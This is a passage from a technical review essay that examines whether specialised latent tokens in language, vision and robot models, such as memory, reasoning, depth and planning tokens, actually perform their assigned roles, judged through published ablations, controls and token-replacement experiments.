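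They don't report ablating the start vector or the comma vector, or swapping the two. Their ablation studies change the position numbers and the order of latent and verbal tokens, but only on Comma_2 and 8_4, neither of which uses FS. *Language Modeling with Learned Meta-Tokens* tests inserted tokens more directly, with runs that set a token's embedding or its position information to zero. We still don't know whether the specialised tokens in Repetition perform the roles assigned to them.

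## Tokens that mark recall and reasoning steps

Sun and colleagues assigned roles to tokens by position, whereas *Disentangling Memory and Reasoning Ability in Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2024) used labelled training data. Models were fine-tuned to write one kind of learned token, a memory token, before a step that recalls a fact and another kind before a step that reasons. "Memory" here means knowledge in the model's weights, not the saved records that memory tokens call up in some AI agents. Models trained with correct labels were more accurate than models trained with shuffled ones, so the labels matter in training. This doesn't show that a memory token makes the model retrieve anything, and later experiments that force or swap similar tokens give reasons to doubt that it does.

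### How GPT-4o labels the training data

Jin and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the training solutions. They gave it the question and the correct answer, and asked for a plan that labeled each step "memory" if it needed factual knowledge or "reason" if it needed reasoning. For each memory step, GPT-4o also wrote a factual question, such as what the Roman Colosseum games were. GPT-4o answered that question in a second call, and the answer became the text of the step.

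LoRA then fine-tunes the smaller model on these solutions by freezing its original weights and training small matrices added to them. Every step starts with the same three prefix tokens, followed by a group of either memory tokens or reason tokens. Each group usually has four or six tokens, each with its own vector. The model learns to predict all these tokens along with the text, so after training it chooses the type of token itself before writing each step.

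The fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B produced the solution below (abridged) for the multiple-choice question "Can water be turned into wine?" Option C is the only negative answer among the four.

| Marker | Step |
|---|---|
| Reason | The question is whether this is biologically or chemically possible. |
| Reason | Work out what each option implies. |
| Memory | It is impossible. Water consists of hydrogen and oxygen, and wine comes from fermented grapes. |
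| Reason | In Christian tradition Jesus turned water into wine at a wedding, but this is symbolic. |
| Reason | A, B and D imply an impossible change. C fits the religious context but not the science. |
| Reason | The answer is C, because it fits the religious context but not the facts. |
| Answer | C |

The answer is correct, but the reason given for it is backwards, because C is the option that agrees with the science. The fourth step is marked as reasoning, but it mostly retells a story that the model must have learned in training.

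### The shuffled-label control

Jin and colleagues tested the labels by shuffling them in the training data, so that a marker no longer indicated what kind of step followed. Average accuracy across three question-answering datasets fell from 73.4% to 66.8% for LLaMA-2-7B and from 82.3% to 79.8% for LLaMA-3.1-8B. Shuffling can leave the number of markers and vectors unchanged, which makes it a better control than any comparison Sun and colleagues reported for function specialisation.

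For two of the sets, CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), they also trained on the same solutions without memory or reason tokens. Comparing the scores separates the effect of having markers from the effect of having correct ones.

| Accuracy (%) | No markers | Shuffled markers | Correct markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, CommonsenseQA | 68.2 | 65.1 | 71.1 |
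| LLaMA-2-7B, TruthfulQA | 70.1 | 70.8 | 78.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 78.3 | 79.5 | 82.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 82.6 | 84.0 | 86.6 |

On the newer model, about two-thirds of the four-point gain depends on the labels being correct. The CommonsenseQA figures deserve more weight, because a difference of 2.8 points there is about 32 of 1,140 test questions, while 2.6 points on TruthfulQA is only about four of roughly 163. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA was 80.7% with no marker tokens, 75.6% with two, 81.2% with four and 79.9% with six, which suggests that swings of a few points can have other causes.

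Shuffling also does harm by making the model predict random labels. If both labels are equally common, the average loss on the first token of each marker cannot fall below log 2, or about 0.69. This noise might explain why shuffled markers did worse than no markers in one case. Using the same marker before every step would be a better comparison, because it would remove the distinction between recall and reasoning without adding this noise.

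Even a perfect version of this control would concern training. It would not reveal what a correctly trained token does when the model is running. Let c be the text so far and r the next step. Leaving aside the answer marker, the probability of r is

p(r | c) = p(memory | c) · p(r | c, memory) + p(reason | c) · p(r | c, reason)

If p(r | c, memory) and p(r | c, reason) are equal, the marker has no effect on the step. It can still match the step nearly every time, because the same context that makes a factual statement likely also makes the memory marker likely. One could test for an effect by holding c fixed, replacing the memory tokens with the reason tokens just after the model writes them, and checking whether the next step changes. Jin and colleagues don't report this test. I would be surprised if the swap had no effect, since every training example pairs a marker with a matching step,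 but the size of the effect is unknown.

### What the check by GPT-4o-mini measures

Jin and colleagues also checked whether the steps match their markers. They asked GPT-4o-mini to classify each step as factual knowledge or reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, its classification agreed with the marker for 94% of memory steps and 71% of reason steps. For comparison, they used a prompt with one worked example to have an ordinary LLaMA-3.1-8B label its own steps. The agreement rates were 93% and 67%, respectively.

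So a model without any learned tokens does almost as well on this set. The gap is wider for memory steps on CommonsenseQA (91% against 83%) and reason steps on TruthfulQA (74% against 62%). Fine-tuning made the labelling more consistent, but nearly three in ten reason steps on StrategyQA still read as statements of fact. This weakens the finding that GPT-4o traced 98.3% of the errors on StrategyQA to steps marked as reasoning, because some of those steps may have failed because of a wrong fact.

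GPT-4o-mini is given only the sentence, without the question or the earlier steps. Its prompt defines factual knowledge in the same words as the prompt GPT-4o was given to label the training data. The check therefore measures how well the fine-tuned model learned GPT-4o's labelling convention.

### Why a step that reads like recall may not be recall

The model generates every token with the same layers, whichever marker came before. The same sentence, such as "Paris is in Europe", could come from a stored association between the two names, from combining two other facts (Paris is in France, France is in Europe), or from copying a phrase in the question.

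*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about written reasoning in general. It treats the text as state, meaning information that one pass through the model leaves for the next, rather than as a description of what happened in between. For example, a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence used in counting problems, writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and uses these values to reach 42, but the list doesn't show how it computed any of them. Another program could compute some of the values internally without writing them. The wine solution has a similar gap, since the written argument isn't what led the model to option C. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) likewise describes steps that set up notation and may help a reader, but that the model doesn't rely on.

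Evidence of a separate recall process would have to come from inside the model. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025), Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues looked for parts of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that are more active in factual questions or in reasoning problems, and disabled them. Disabling the recall parts lowered accuracy by 15% on recall and 2% on reasoning. Disabling the reasoning parts lowered accuracy by 3% on recall and 14% on reasoning, and disabling random parts of equal size lowered it by 2% on both. This is a double dissociation, in which each intervention mainly harms a different function.

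The evidence is weak because there were only 30 questions of each kind. The two kinds also differ in ways other than whether they are meant to require recall or reasoning. Many of the reasoning problems are puzzles about unfamiliar languages, so the "reasoning" parts might be responding to the languages. One of the simpler examples asks which continent Paris is in, given that Paris is the capital of France and France is in Europe, and a model could answer it by recall alone. But the design is still the right way to test Jin's tokens. If a memory marker starts a recall process, disabling the recall parts should damage the steps after memory markers more than those after reason markers.

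### Planning tokens and types found by clustering

Jin's markers build on *Guiding Language Model Reasoning with Planning Tokens*, in which Wang, Caccia and colleagues (2023) put learned tokens before each line of a worked solution, with a different group of tokens for each type of step. They tried three ways of choosing the types. One uses the arithmetic operator in the line, so an addition gets the "plus" tokens. The other two need no human categories and instead run the solution through a language model, average the model's last-layer hidden states over each step, and sort the averages into about five groups. One sorts them with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and the other with SQ-VAE, a small neural network that learns the groups.

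Their baseline, called General, puts the same tokens before every step. Jin's experiment had no such shared marker. The average below covers three mathematics datasets and StrategyQA. The operator method has no average because it doesn't apply to StrategyQA.

| Accuracy (%) | No planning tokens | General | Operator | K-means | SQ-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 38.2 | 38.5 | 39.5 | 39.1 | 40.0 |
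| Llama 2 7B, average | 34.9 | 35.5 | – | 37.1 | 37.8 |
| Llama 2 13B, GSM8K | 44.6 | 47.9 | 41.9 | 49.6 | 50.6 |
| Llama 2 13B, average | 40.7 | 42.2 | – | 43.4 | 43.9 |

Types found by clustering beat the shared marker on average for both models. The extra vectors probably don't explain the gain, because they add only on the order of 100,000 parameters to the more than 20 million that LoRA already trains. A label that makes sense to people is evidently not enough to improve accuracy, since the operator tokens, which have the clearest names, did worst on the larger model. They scored six points below General on GSM8K and also below having no planning tokens.

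The advantage is less stable than it appears from the averages. When Wang and colleagues varied the number of tokens per step on GSM8K, SQ-VAE beat General by 2.1 points with two tokens and 0.3 with six, but trailed it by 0.1 with ten. They also didn't run a control that assigned steps to the five groups at random, as Jin and colleagues later did for their own labels.

Both papers use attention to argue that the model relies on the markers. Jin and colleagues show heat maps of one attention head on two solutions, in which the markers receive more weight than ordinary tokens. LLaMA-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so two examples from one head are weak evidence about the rest. The maps also don't establish the difference between memory and reason tokens that Jin and colleagues claim. Wang and colleagues averaged attention over all layers and heads of Llama 2 7B. An SQ-VAE planning token received a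 mean weight of 0.0070, compared with 0.0043 for an ordinary token and 0.0009 for a General token. This is much better evidence that the model treats typed markers differently from shared ones, though attention weights alone can't show what a marker changes.

*CIRF* (Lee, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a successor to this method, removes the text that the marker introduces. It clusters reasoning steps in a similar way, replaces each step with its token, and keeps at most a short result, such as an intermediate number. The paper reports that the tokens alone are enough for a correct answer in more than 70% of examples. This would be evidence that the tokens perform their assigned roles only if the wrong tokens did worse, because the model may be able to answer some of the questions without any tokens. The written results also matter, since pruning them most heavily lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy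 on GSM8K by 16.5 points.

### Forcing and swapping control tokens

*Reasoning with Reinforced Functional Token Tuning* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses learned tokens for actions such as clarifying the question or posing a subproblem. During training, a search program forces different tokens at the same point, choosing them for the model, and compares the continuations. For Qwen2.5-7B, training with this search gave an average accuracy of 73.9%, compared with 72.3% with random sampling. The forced tokens seem to produce useful variety, but arbitrary distinct tokens might do the same. The ablations don't test this, because they remove stages of training without swapping any tokens.

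More direct tests come from models with a thinking mode and a direct-answer mode. Their control tags are part of the prompt format and not strictly latent tokens, but they raise the same question of whether a token does what its name implies. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) forced Qwen3-8B into each mode. On the competition problems of AIME24, thinking mode scored 63% with an average of 11,394 tokens, and direct mode scored 24% with 4,062. The tags therefore have a large effect, but they don't reliably turn reasoning off, since a judge model found reasoning in 92% to 100% of the direct-mode outputs from three sizes of Qwen3.

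*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* suggests that the two training objectives interfere and that gradients from the long reasoning examples dominate, but its experiments don't test this. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) attributes the problem to the feed-forward weights that the modes share. Separating the modes in the architecture made direct answers shorter and more accurate and reduced the reasoning in them. If this explanation is right, giving each function its own token leaves much of the conflict in place, because the same weights process both functions.

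*Mid-Think* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest example of a token swap. Attention maps suggested that the important token was "Okay", the word with which Qwen3-8B usually begins its reasoning, and not the tag before it. The paper tested this by changing the tag and the word separately at the start of the model's response.

| Start of the response | MATH500 (%) | AIME (%) | Count of "wait" on MATH500 |
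|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking tag, then "Okay" | 94.6 | 71.6 | 81,367 |
| Tag named "reason", then "Okay" | 94.0 | 72.7 | 81,075 |
| No tag, then "Okay" | 94.1 | 72.7 | 80,272 |
| Empty thinking block | 83.2 | 21.3 | 2,082 |
| Empty thinking block, then "Okay" | 92.3 | 55.3 | 33,724 |

Once "Okay" is present, the tag makes almost no difference. In normal use, the tag may matter by making "Okay" the likely next word, and a run with the tag followed by a different word would help test this. The trigger also depends on the training data. In a model whose training examples began with "We need", attention shifted to "We". *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026) reports a related result for a reasoning-only model. After fine-tuning, several different prefix sentences worked as mode switches, regardless of their content.

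These results make it plausible that Jin's markers steer the text, as any token would if training consistently paired it with one kind of step. They also count against inferring from a marker's name which process the model carries out.

### A recall token that enforces copying

A token can trigger a process by design if the program that runs the model responds to it. *RecaLLM* (Whitecross and Rahimi, 2026) trains a model to write a start-recall token when it needs something from earlier in the text. Until the recall ends, the program finds every place where the words copied so far occur, and gives zero probability to all tokens except those that come next in one of those places and the token that ends the recall. If the text contains "the code for Lyon is 4817" and no other mention of Lyon's code, a model that has copied "the code for Lyon is" can only continue with 4817 or end the recall.

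Whitecross and Rahimi also trained a version with the same tokens and rewards but without the rule that enforces exact copying. On tasks where the model had to solve a problem and then look up a value, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 72.1%. Without the rule, the token only marks a recall step, as Jin's does, so the 20.7-point difference is the contribution of the enforced copying. On questions that needed one passage, however, the rule lowered accuracy from 69.5% to 63.4%. It guarantees an exact copy, but the model still has to choose the right passage. No comparable rule is available for Jin's memory steps, because nobody can list the facts in a model's weights and block everything else.

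## Tokens trained to predict motion, depth and objects

Jin's markers got their roles from labels on text. Vision models and robot controllers allow stricter roles, because each group of latent tokens can have its own training target, such as a depth map of the scene. In DreamVLA, a robot controller, separate groups did better than shared tokens, but only with an attention mask that stopped the groups from attending to one another. In Chain-of-Visual-Thought, which answers questions about images, decoders can turn the tokens into depth maps and object outlines. These outputs are better evidence of a token's content than a label is, but they don't establish that the answer depends on that content.

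### What DreamVLA's tokens learn to predict

*DreamVLA* (2025) presents a vision-language-action model, which takes an instruction, camera images and the position of a robot arm and returns the arm's next movements. Its core is GPT-2 Medium, a transformer with 24 layers and about 345 million weights. Three groups of nine latent tokens, which robotics papers usually call queries, follow the tokens for the words, images and arm. One group is assigned to predict which regions will move, another how far away things will be, and the third which objects will be where. A separate action token gathers information for the movement. A second network uses this token's final hidden state to refine random noise into a movement.

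During training, small decoders turn each group's final hidden states into a prediction about a moment slightly in the future, and each prediction has its own loss.

For motion, a tracking program follows a grid of points through the video, one every eight pixels. Points that move faster than a threshold, such as one pixel per frame, mark the moving regions. The decoder reconstructs the future image from the motion tokens, but the training loss counts only errors inside those regions, so storing a static background in the tokens does not lower it.

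The depth loss is the average squared difference between the predicted map d̂ and a target map d:

L_depth = (1/N) Σ (d̂ᵢ − α dᵢ)²

Here N is the number of pixels, and the target comes from a depth sensor or from Depth-Anything, a model that estimates depth from ordinary images. The factor α rescales the target, because a single image doesn't determine whether a scene is small and near or large and far. The best-fitting factor is α = Σ d̂ᵢdᵢ / Σ dᵢ². If the target depths are 1 and 2 and the predictions are 2 and 4, α is 2 and the loss is zero. (The formula in *DreamVLA* has Σ dᵢ in the denominator, which would not cancel the scale and looks like a misprint.)

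The semantic tokens predict features computed by SAM, a model that outlines objects. Let ĉ be the predicted feature at one place in the image, c the true future feature there, and c_k the true features at all the places being compared. The loss is

L_sem = −log [exp(ĉ·c/τ) / Σₖ exp(ĉ·cₖ/τ)]

where τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between places. It is low when the prediction resembles the feature at its own place more than the features elsewhere. With two places and scaled scores of 2 for the right one and 0 for the wrong one, the loss is 0.13. With the scores reversed it is 2.13.

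The total adds these losses to the error in the movement:

L = 0.1 L_motion + 0.001 L_depth + 0.1 L_sem + L_action

After training, the model runs without the three decoders. It keeps the latent tokens, which add 3 milliseconds to each pass, for a total of 91 milliseconds.

### How the mask keeps the groups apart

Training each group of tokens with its own loss does not guarantee that the group holds only its own kind of information. In a transformer with ordinary backward attention, the semantic tokens could attend to the motion and depth tokens before them. DreamVLA's mask prevents this by setting the attention weights between groups to zero in every layer. Each group can still attend to the words, images and arm position. These shared tokens come before the groups in the input, so they can't pass information from one group to another within the same time step. The action token can attend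 to all three groups.

The mask also changes which losses train which vectors. Let z_d be the depth tokens' learned vectors. With the groups separated, their gradient is

dL/dz_d = 0.001 ∂L_depth/∂z_d + ∂L_action/∂z_d

The motion and semantic losses contribute no gradient to z_d, because neither prediction can depend on it. Without the mask, the semantic tokens could attend to the depth tokens, and the semantic loss would then affect z_d's gradient too. The action loss still reaches every group, and all four losses update the transformer weights that the groups share, so the gradient conflict described earlier could still arise in those weights.

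Other systems have since adopted the arrangement. *V-Link* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a robot model separate spatial and semantic tokens, with a mask between them and losses for depth and for outlining objects. *LookAnything* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the arrangement to work out where a person in an image is looking. Its three groups of tokens predict depth, the person's head position and the gaze target, and the mask is meant to stop depth gradients from interfering with the gaze tokens.

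A mask also makes a trained model easier to examine. Without one, depth information could reach the action token through the motion tokens, and removing the depth group would then understate its contribution. *EWAM* (2026), which separates the video and language streams of a robot model in the same way, argues that this makes the action's attention a well-defined measure of which source it retrieves from. The mask does remove that ambiguity about sources, but attention still doesn't measure how much each source affects the movement.

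### Separate tokens against shared ones

DreamVLA's main test is CALVIN, a simulated tabletop with drawers, switches and blocks. Training uses three versions of the environment and testing uses a fourth. In each of 1,000 attempts, the robot gets five instructions in a row, and its score is the average number it completes before failing.

| Version | Average tasks completed, out of five |
|---|---|
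| No predictions | 3.64 |
| Motion only | 4.32 |
| Motion and depth | 4.40 |
| Motion, depth and semantics; separate tokens and mask | 4.44 |
| Same predictions; shared tokens | 4.17 |
| Same predictions; separate tokens, ordinary causal mask | 3.75 |

The model with separate tokens completed an average of 0.27 more tasks per attempt than the one with shared tokens. Each version was tested on 1,000 attempts, which gives the difference a standard error of about 0.06, so chance variation in the test is unlikely to explain it. It is harder to rule out chance differences between training runs, because *DreamVLA* reports no repeated runs.

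The shared version also has less room for each prediction, because it divides every vector into four parts and assigns each part to a different signal. A hidden state in GPT-2 Medium has 1,024 numbers, so each signal gets 256. If the shared set has nine tokens too, that leaves 2,304 numbers per signal, compared with 9,216 in the separated version. The paper includes a partial test of how much this matters, in which cutting each separate group from nine tokens to four (4,096 numbers per signal) lowered the score from 4.44 to 4.32. Capacity could account for a good part of the 0.27 difference, although more room isn't always better, since sixteen tokens per group scored 4.33. A fairer comparison would use 27 shared tokens and let every decoder use all of each vector.

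The comparison of masks doesn't have this problem, because both versions have the same tokens and losses. When the designers replaced their mask with an ordinary causal one, the reported average number of completed tasks fell from 4.44 to 3.75. But 3.75 doesn't match the paper's own success rates. The average must equal the sum of the shares of attempts that complete at least one task, at least two, and so on up to five. For the causal version, these shares are 94.2%, 86.5%, 78.4%, 71.3% and 62.7%, which add up to 3.93. For the full system and the shared version, the sums match the reported averages.

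Either figure is well below the 4.32 of the version that predicts only motion. The robot did worse with depth and semantic tokens that could read the other groups than without them, and a lack of capacity can't explain that. This is the paper's strongest evidence that the functions can interfere with each other. Separate vectors alone didn't help, since with the causal mask they did worse than shared tokens.

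*DreamVLA* attributes both losses of performance to "cross-talk", the unwanted mixing of signals. That explanation is incomplete. Shared tokens mix the signals inside a single vector, so they should do worst, but they beat separate tokens under the causal mask by at least 0.24. The causal mask may also have hurt performance by changing how tokens within a group attend to each other, since the original mask combines causal and non-causal attention. Testing the original mask with only the links between groups restored would settle whether it did.

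### Dropping a target does not remove a token

DreamVLA tests what each prediction contributes by training the model with one target at a time. Only motion helped. Predicting depth or semantic features alone often made the robot perform worse than predicting nothing. The paper attributes this to the losses for those targets, which are large and noisy and pull the shared network away from what it needs to learn to predict actions. Each of these runs had only one group of prediction tokens, so a mask between groups could not have prevented the damage.

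They also trained one model with all the targets and others that each left one out, labeled "All-X". Leaving out motion reduced performance the most. Leaving out the features of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, did not reduce it, so the final system uses only SAM's features for semantics.

"All minus depth" and the other models in this comparison were each trained without the missing target, so their shared weights are different and their remaining tokens could have taken over the missing function. The results therefore measure the value of including a target in training. Measuring the role of the trained depth tokens would require ablating them in the finished model. An appendix suggests pruning some of the groups to save time but gives no scores for a pruned model.

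*SeGo-WAM* (2026) shows that the two measurements can give very different results. In this robot model, one stream of tokens predicts the colour image, while other streams predict depth and semantics. A mask prevents every other stream, including the action, from reading the colour tokens. Training with the colour tokens still improves the action, so removing the colour target would lower the score.

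*What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison that helps to separate the value of a target from the value of dedicated tokens. It classes DreamVLA with methods that add latent tokens to predict the future. It compares a representative of these methods, with a single target, to a design that has no extra tokens and applies the prediction loss directly to the ordinary image tokens. Both designs learned to predict features from DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2. The figures are success rates. Qwen3-VL-2B had no earlier training on robots, but π0.5 did.

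| Model and test (%) | No prediction | Loss on image tokens | Dedicated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, LIBERO-Plus | 71.8 | 74.1 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, RoboTwin, familiar scenes | 52.3 | 62.3 | 64.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, RoboTwin, altered scenes | 12.7 | 14.8 | 12.6 |
| π0.5, RoboTwin, familiar scenes | 69.1 | 63.6 | 68.7 |
| π0.5, RoboTwin, altered scenes | 46.4 | 41.0 | 46.2 |

On familiar scenes, training with dedicated tokens gained 12.4 points, while applying the loss to image tokens, with no extra tokens, gained 10.0. The model without extra tokens did better in the two tests with unfamiliar conditions. Most of the benefit in these tests seems to come from learning to predict the future, whichever tokens the loss applies to. Dedicated tokens had a clearer advantage on long tasks, where they raised success from 30.7% to 57.0%, compared with 48.8% when the loss was applied to image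 tokens.

π0.5 gained nothing from either design. The loss on image tokens cost it more than five points, perhaps because it distorted visual features that earlier training had already adapted to robots, as Ma and colleagues suggest. Dedicated tokens left performance almost unchanged. A separate place for a new target may be useful mainly as protection for the rest of the model, which is a more modest purpose than specialisation.

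### How Chain-of-Visual-Thought trains its tokens

In *Chain-of-Visual-Thought*, Qin, Wei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that takes images and text and answers in words, to produce latent tokens with separate targets before its answer. In a typical response, the model writes a sentence about the image's segmentation, with latent tokens in place of a description. It does the same for depth and for general visual features, then answers the question.

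The paper uses up to 20 latent tokens in four groups. Each group learns from an existing vision model, which the paper calls an expert.

| Group | Tokens | Expert | How the expert trains the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 8 | SAM | Each token prompts SAM's decoder to outline one object |
| Depth | 4 | DepthAnything v2 | Each token weights the expert's image features to form a depth map |
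| Edge | 4 | PIDINet | Each token filters the expert's image features to form an edge map |
| DINO | 4 | DINOv2 | The tokens have to reproduce the expert's features |

A small projection layer first converts the tokens to a form that the expert can use. For segmentation, SAM supplies eight reliable outlines of regions in the image, and the tokens' eight outlines have to match them. An algorithm pairs the predicted outlines with the target outlines to minimize the total error, and the loss applies to those pairs, so no token has to find a particular object. For depth, training averages the four predicted maps and compares the result with the expert's own map. It does the same with the four edge maps.

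Unlike DreamVLA, the model generates its tokens in sequence under ordinary next-token prediction, so later groups can attend to earlier ones. Only the losses keep the groups' functions separate. In the first three of four training stages, the model learns to interpret the tokens, then to generate them, then to use them before answering. In the last stage, training omits some groups at random so the model doesn't depend on a fixed pattern.

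### What a decoded picture verifies

The decoders can turn the tokens back into pictures at any time. In one example, the question is about marked points on a photograph. A segmentation token decodes to an outline around point B, which is on a face. The depth tokens decode to a map that shows the face as nearer than its surroundings. Qin and colleagues treat such pictures as a view of the model's visual reasoning.

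What we can learn about a token from a decoded picture depends on what else the decoder receives. DreamVLA's decoders receive only the group's hidden states and some learned placeholders with fixed positions, so anything in the picture that is specific to the scene must have come through the tokens. The decoded depth maps are coarse, but they verify that the depth tokens carry depth information.

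In Chain-of-Visual-Thought, three of the four decoders also receive the expert's own features of the image. A depth token T and the expert's features F produce a map by

D̂ = softmax(T · Fᵀ)

so the value at each place depends on the dot product of the token with the features there. Suppose the expert describes each place by two numbers, depth and brightness, and an image has two places with features (1, 5) and (3, 2). The token (1, 0) gives scores of 1 and 3, which is the correct order of depth. The same token would work for every other image, because it only picks out the number that already holds the depth. A convincing depth map is therefore compatible with a token that contains nothing about the image at all.

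The real features have many more numbers, but DepthAnything learned them to estimate depth, so a nearly constant token could plausibly do well. One test would be to decode a token from one photograph with the expert's features from another. A good depth map of the second photograph would show that the detail came from the expert. The segmentation tokens probably have to carry more information, since they must specify which object SAM's decoder should outline. The DINO tokens have to supply their content themselves, because their loss compares them with the expert's features, which the projection layer does not receive.

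Lu and colleagues took more care over this. They gave their depth decoder only the spatial tokens and kept it small, at about 2.3 million parameters, so that the tokens would have to hold the depth information. They also plotted the averaged states of the two token groups for 5,000 observations, and the groups formed separate clusters. The plot is weaker evidence, because separately trained vectors differ anyway.

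Another V-Link measurement shows that information can be present in one part of a model and hard to recover in another. Small probes were trained to recover depth from a frozen GR00T N1.6, the robot model on which V-Link builds. Their average error was 0.015 with features from the part that processes images and language, and 0.071 with features from the part that produces movements. A picture decoded from the first part would not have revealed this loss. V-Link reduced it by feeding the two groups of tokens directly to the part that produces movements.

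Even perfect decoding, like a successful probe, would not show that the answer depends on the token. In both systems, the final step can also read the image directly, so the model could produce a correct depth token and then work out the answer from the image without using the token. *Ablate-to-Validate* (Zhang, Bigverdi and Krishna, 2026) also distinguishes predicting visual tokens from using their content.

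### Which groups help with which questions

Qin and colleagues trained versions of the model with different groups of tokens and tested them on CV-Bench, a set of questions about counting, position, depth and distance. If the tokens perform their assigned roles, depth tokens should help most with depth and segmentation tokens with counting.

| Groups in training | CV-Bench overall (%) | Counting | Depth | Distance |
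|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74.5 | 65.0 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Segmentation | 77.9 | 66.0 | 80.8 | 80.5 |
| Depth | 78.7 | 65.4 | 83.2 | 78.2 |
| DINO | 71.3 | 64.7 | 72.3 | 66.7 |
| Segmentation, depth, DINO | 80.0 | 66.2 | 86.8 | 82.5 |
| All four | 79.8 | 66.1 | 89.2 | 80.5 |

Depth and segmentation tokens each had a slight advantage on the task closest to their function, but their benefits overlapped considerably. Depth tokens beat segmentation tokens by 2.4 points on depth, and segmentation tokens did better by 0.6 points on counting. Segmentation tokens alone still raised the depth score by eight points, more than three-quarters of the gain from depth tokens. They also beat depth tokens on distance, even though distance is a question about three-dimensional space too. Adding edge tokens raised the depth score but lowered the distance score.

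DINO tokens alone made the model worse, much as semantic features did in DreamVLA, so giving a group of tokens its own target doesn't guarantee that the group will be useful. Part of the larger combinations' advantage could come from longer training. Models with three groups trained for 17,000 steps and those with four for 20,000, compared with 14,000 for a single group.

Each row is a separately trained model, so these results have the same limitation as DreamVLA's All-X runs. The controls do establish that the targets matter, since extra tokens alone didn't help. On CV-Bench, fine-tuning on the same data without latent tokens gave 76.6%, adding 16 ordinary tokens with no visual targets gave 75.7%, and using a total of 16 segmentation, depth and DINO tokens gave 80.0%. But the visual losses train the model's LoRA matrices as well as the tokens, and better visual processing in those matrices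 could raise the score even if the model used none of the latent tokens when answering.

Accuracy also depended on how the tokens were trained and how many there were. When depth tokens had to match the expert's features directly, without a decoder, accuracy fell from 78.7% to 77.0%. Skipping the first two stages of training lowered the three-group version's accuracy from 80.0% to 78.2%. Using 32 segmentation tokens instead of eight lowered accuracy to 73.9%, below that of the original model.

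The final stage of training makes a better test possible, because the model is trained to answer with groups of tokens missing, so leaving some out at test time would not be entirely unfamiliar. If leaving out the depth tokens reduced performance on depth questions more than on counting questions, and leaving out the segmentation tokens had the opposite effect, that would be a double dissociation. Qin and colleagues report no such test.

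### Replacing the tokens in a trained model

Zhang, Bigverdi and Krishna intervened on the trained model by replacing the latent tokens' vectors just before the model used them. They then measured accuracy on the two halves of CV-Bench. The 3D half has the questions about depth and distance.

| Replacement | CV-Bench 2D (%) | CV-Bench 3D (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.26 | 80.83 |
| Copies of the first token | 76.26 | 80.83 |
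| Random vectors with matching statistics | 74.65 | 79.17 |
| Zeros | 58.97 | 69.00 |
| Unmatched random vectors | 21.39 | 19.00 |

Replacing the tokens with random vectors of roughly the same average and spread lowered scores by less than two points. Zeros and unmatched noise lowered scores far more, but possibly only because they are unlike anything in the model's training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model relies more on the tokens' general statistics than on their detailed content. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports similar insensitivity in four other visual systems.

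According to the table's title, the replaced tokens were depth tokens, but the description of the method also lists segmentation and DINO tokens. If only depth tokens were replaced, the result is evidence against their assigned role, because removing depth information should have hurt the 3D questions more than the 2D ones. Replacing the tokens with zeros lowered accuracy by 17.3 points on the 2D questions and 11.8 on the 3D ones, while matched random vectors lowered both by about 1.6 points.

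However, the test replaced only the input embeddings of the placeholders that mark where the latent tokens go. Those positions can still attend to the image in every later layer, and so can rebuild their content from it. Replacing only the input embeddings would also explain why copying the first token left the results unchanged to two decimal places. If all placeholders in a group have the same embedding, as repeated vocabulary tokens normally do, the copy is identical to the original. The experiment thus shows that the answer depends little on the input embeddings at those positions. Activation patching with hidden states from another image could test whether the answer depends on what the model computes there.

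*Z-sight* (2026) ran a closer equivalent on a robot model, with very different results. The model predicts the future as a stream of latent tokens and bases its actions on that stream. Replacing the stream with a valid prediction from another episode keeps its statistics intact and makes only the content wrong. This reduced success to 7.5% and 4.0% in the two RoboTwin test settings. The same trained model otherwise succeeds about 83% and 38% of the time when it finishes predicting before it acts. Replacing its prediction with the true future reduced the error in its movements by 11.9%, so better content also improved its actions. The robot clearly uses its prediction, but the prediction is all in one stream, so the experiment can't show whether motion, depth and objects have separate tokens with separate functions.

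## Memory tokens in AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over several turns and can call tools, such as a search engine, between them. Many agents save notes or past attempts as text. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, uses the term latent memory for information that an agent carries in its internal vectors instead. An auxiliary model can produce this memory by generating latent tokens while the agent works. MemGen (September 2025) does this without assigning roles to the tokens. Its designers named groups of them, such as "planning memory", after seeing what went wrong when they were removed. VisMem (November 2025) fixed its roles before training, with separate tokens and generators for short-term and long-term visual memory. Removing parts of either system has selective effects, but neither study shows that the names describe what the tokens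 do.

### How MemGen generates its tokens

*MemGen* (Zhang, Fu and Yan, 2025) freezes the agent's language model and attaches two LoRA adapters to it, a trigger that determines when to insert latent tokens and a weaver that generates them.

The trigger acts only at delimiters such as commas and full stops. It takes the hidden states of the text so far and computes a probability, and the program then draws a yes or a no with that probability. If the result is yes, the weaver takes the same hidden states and returns K new vectors:

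[m₁, …, m_K] = W(h₁, …, h_{j−1})

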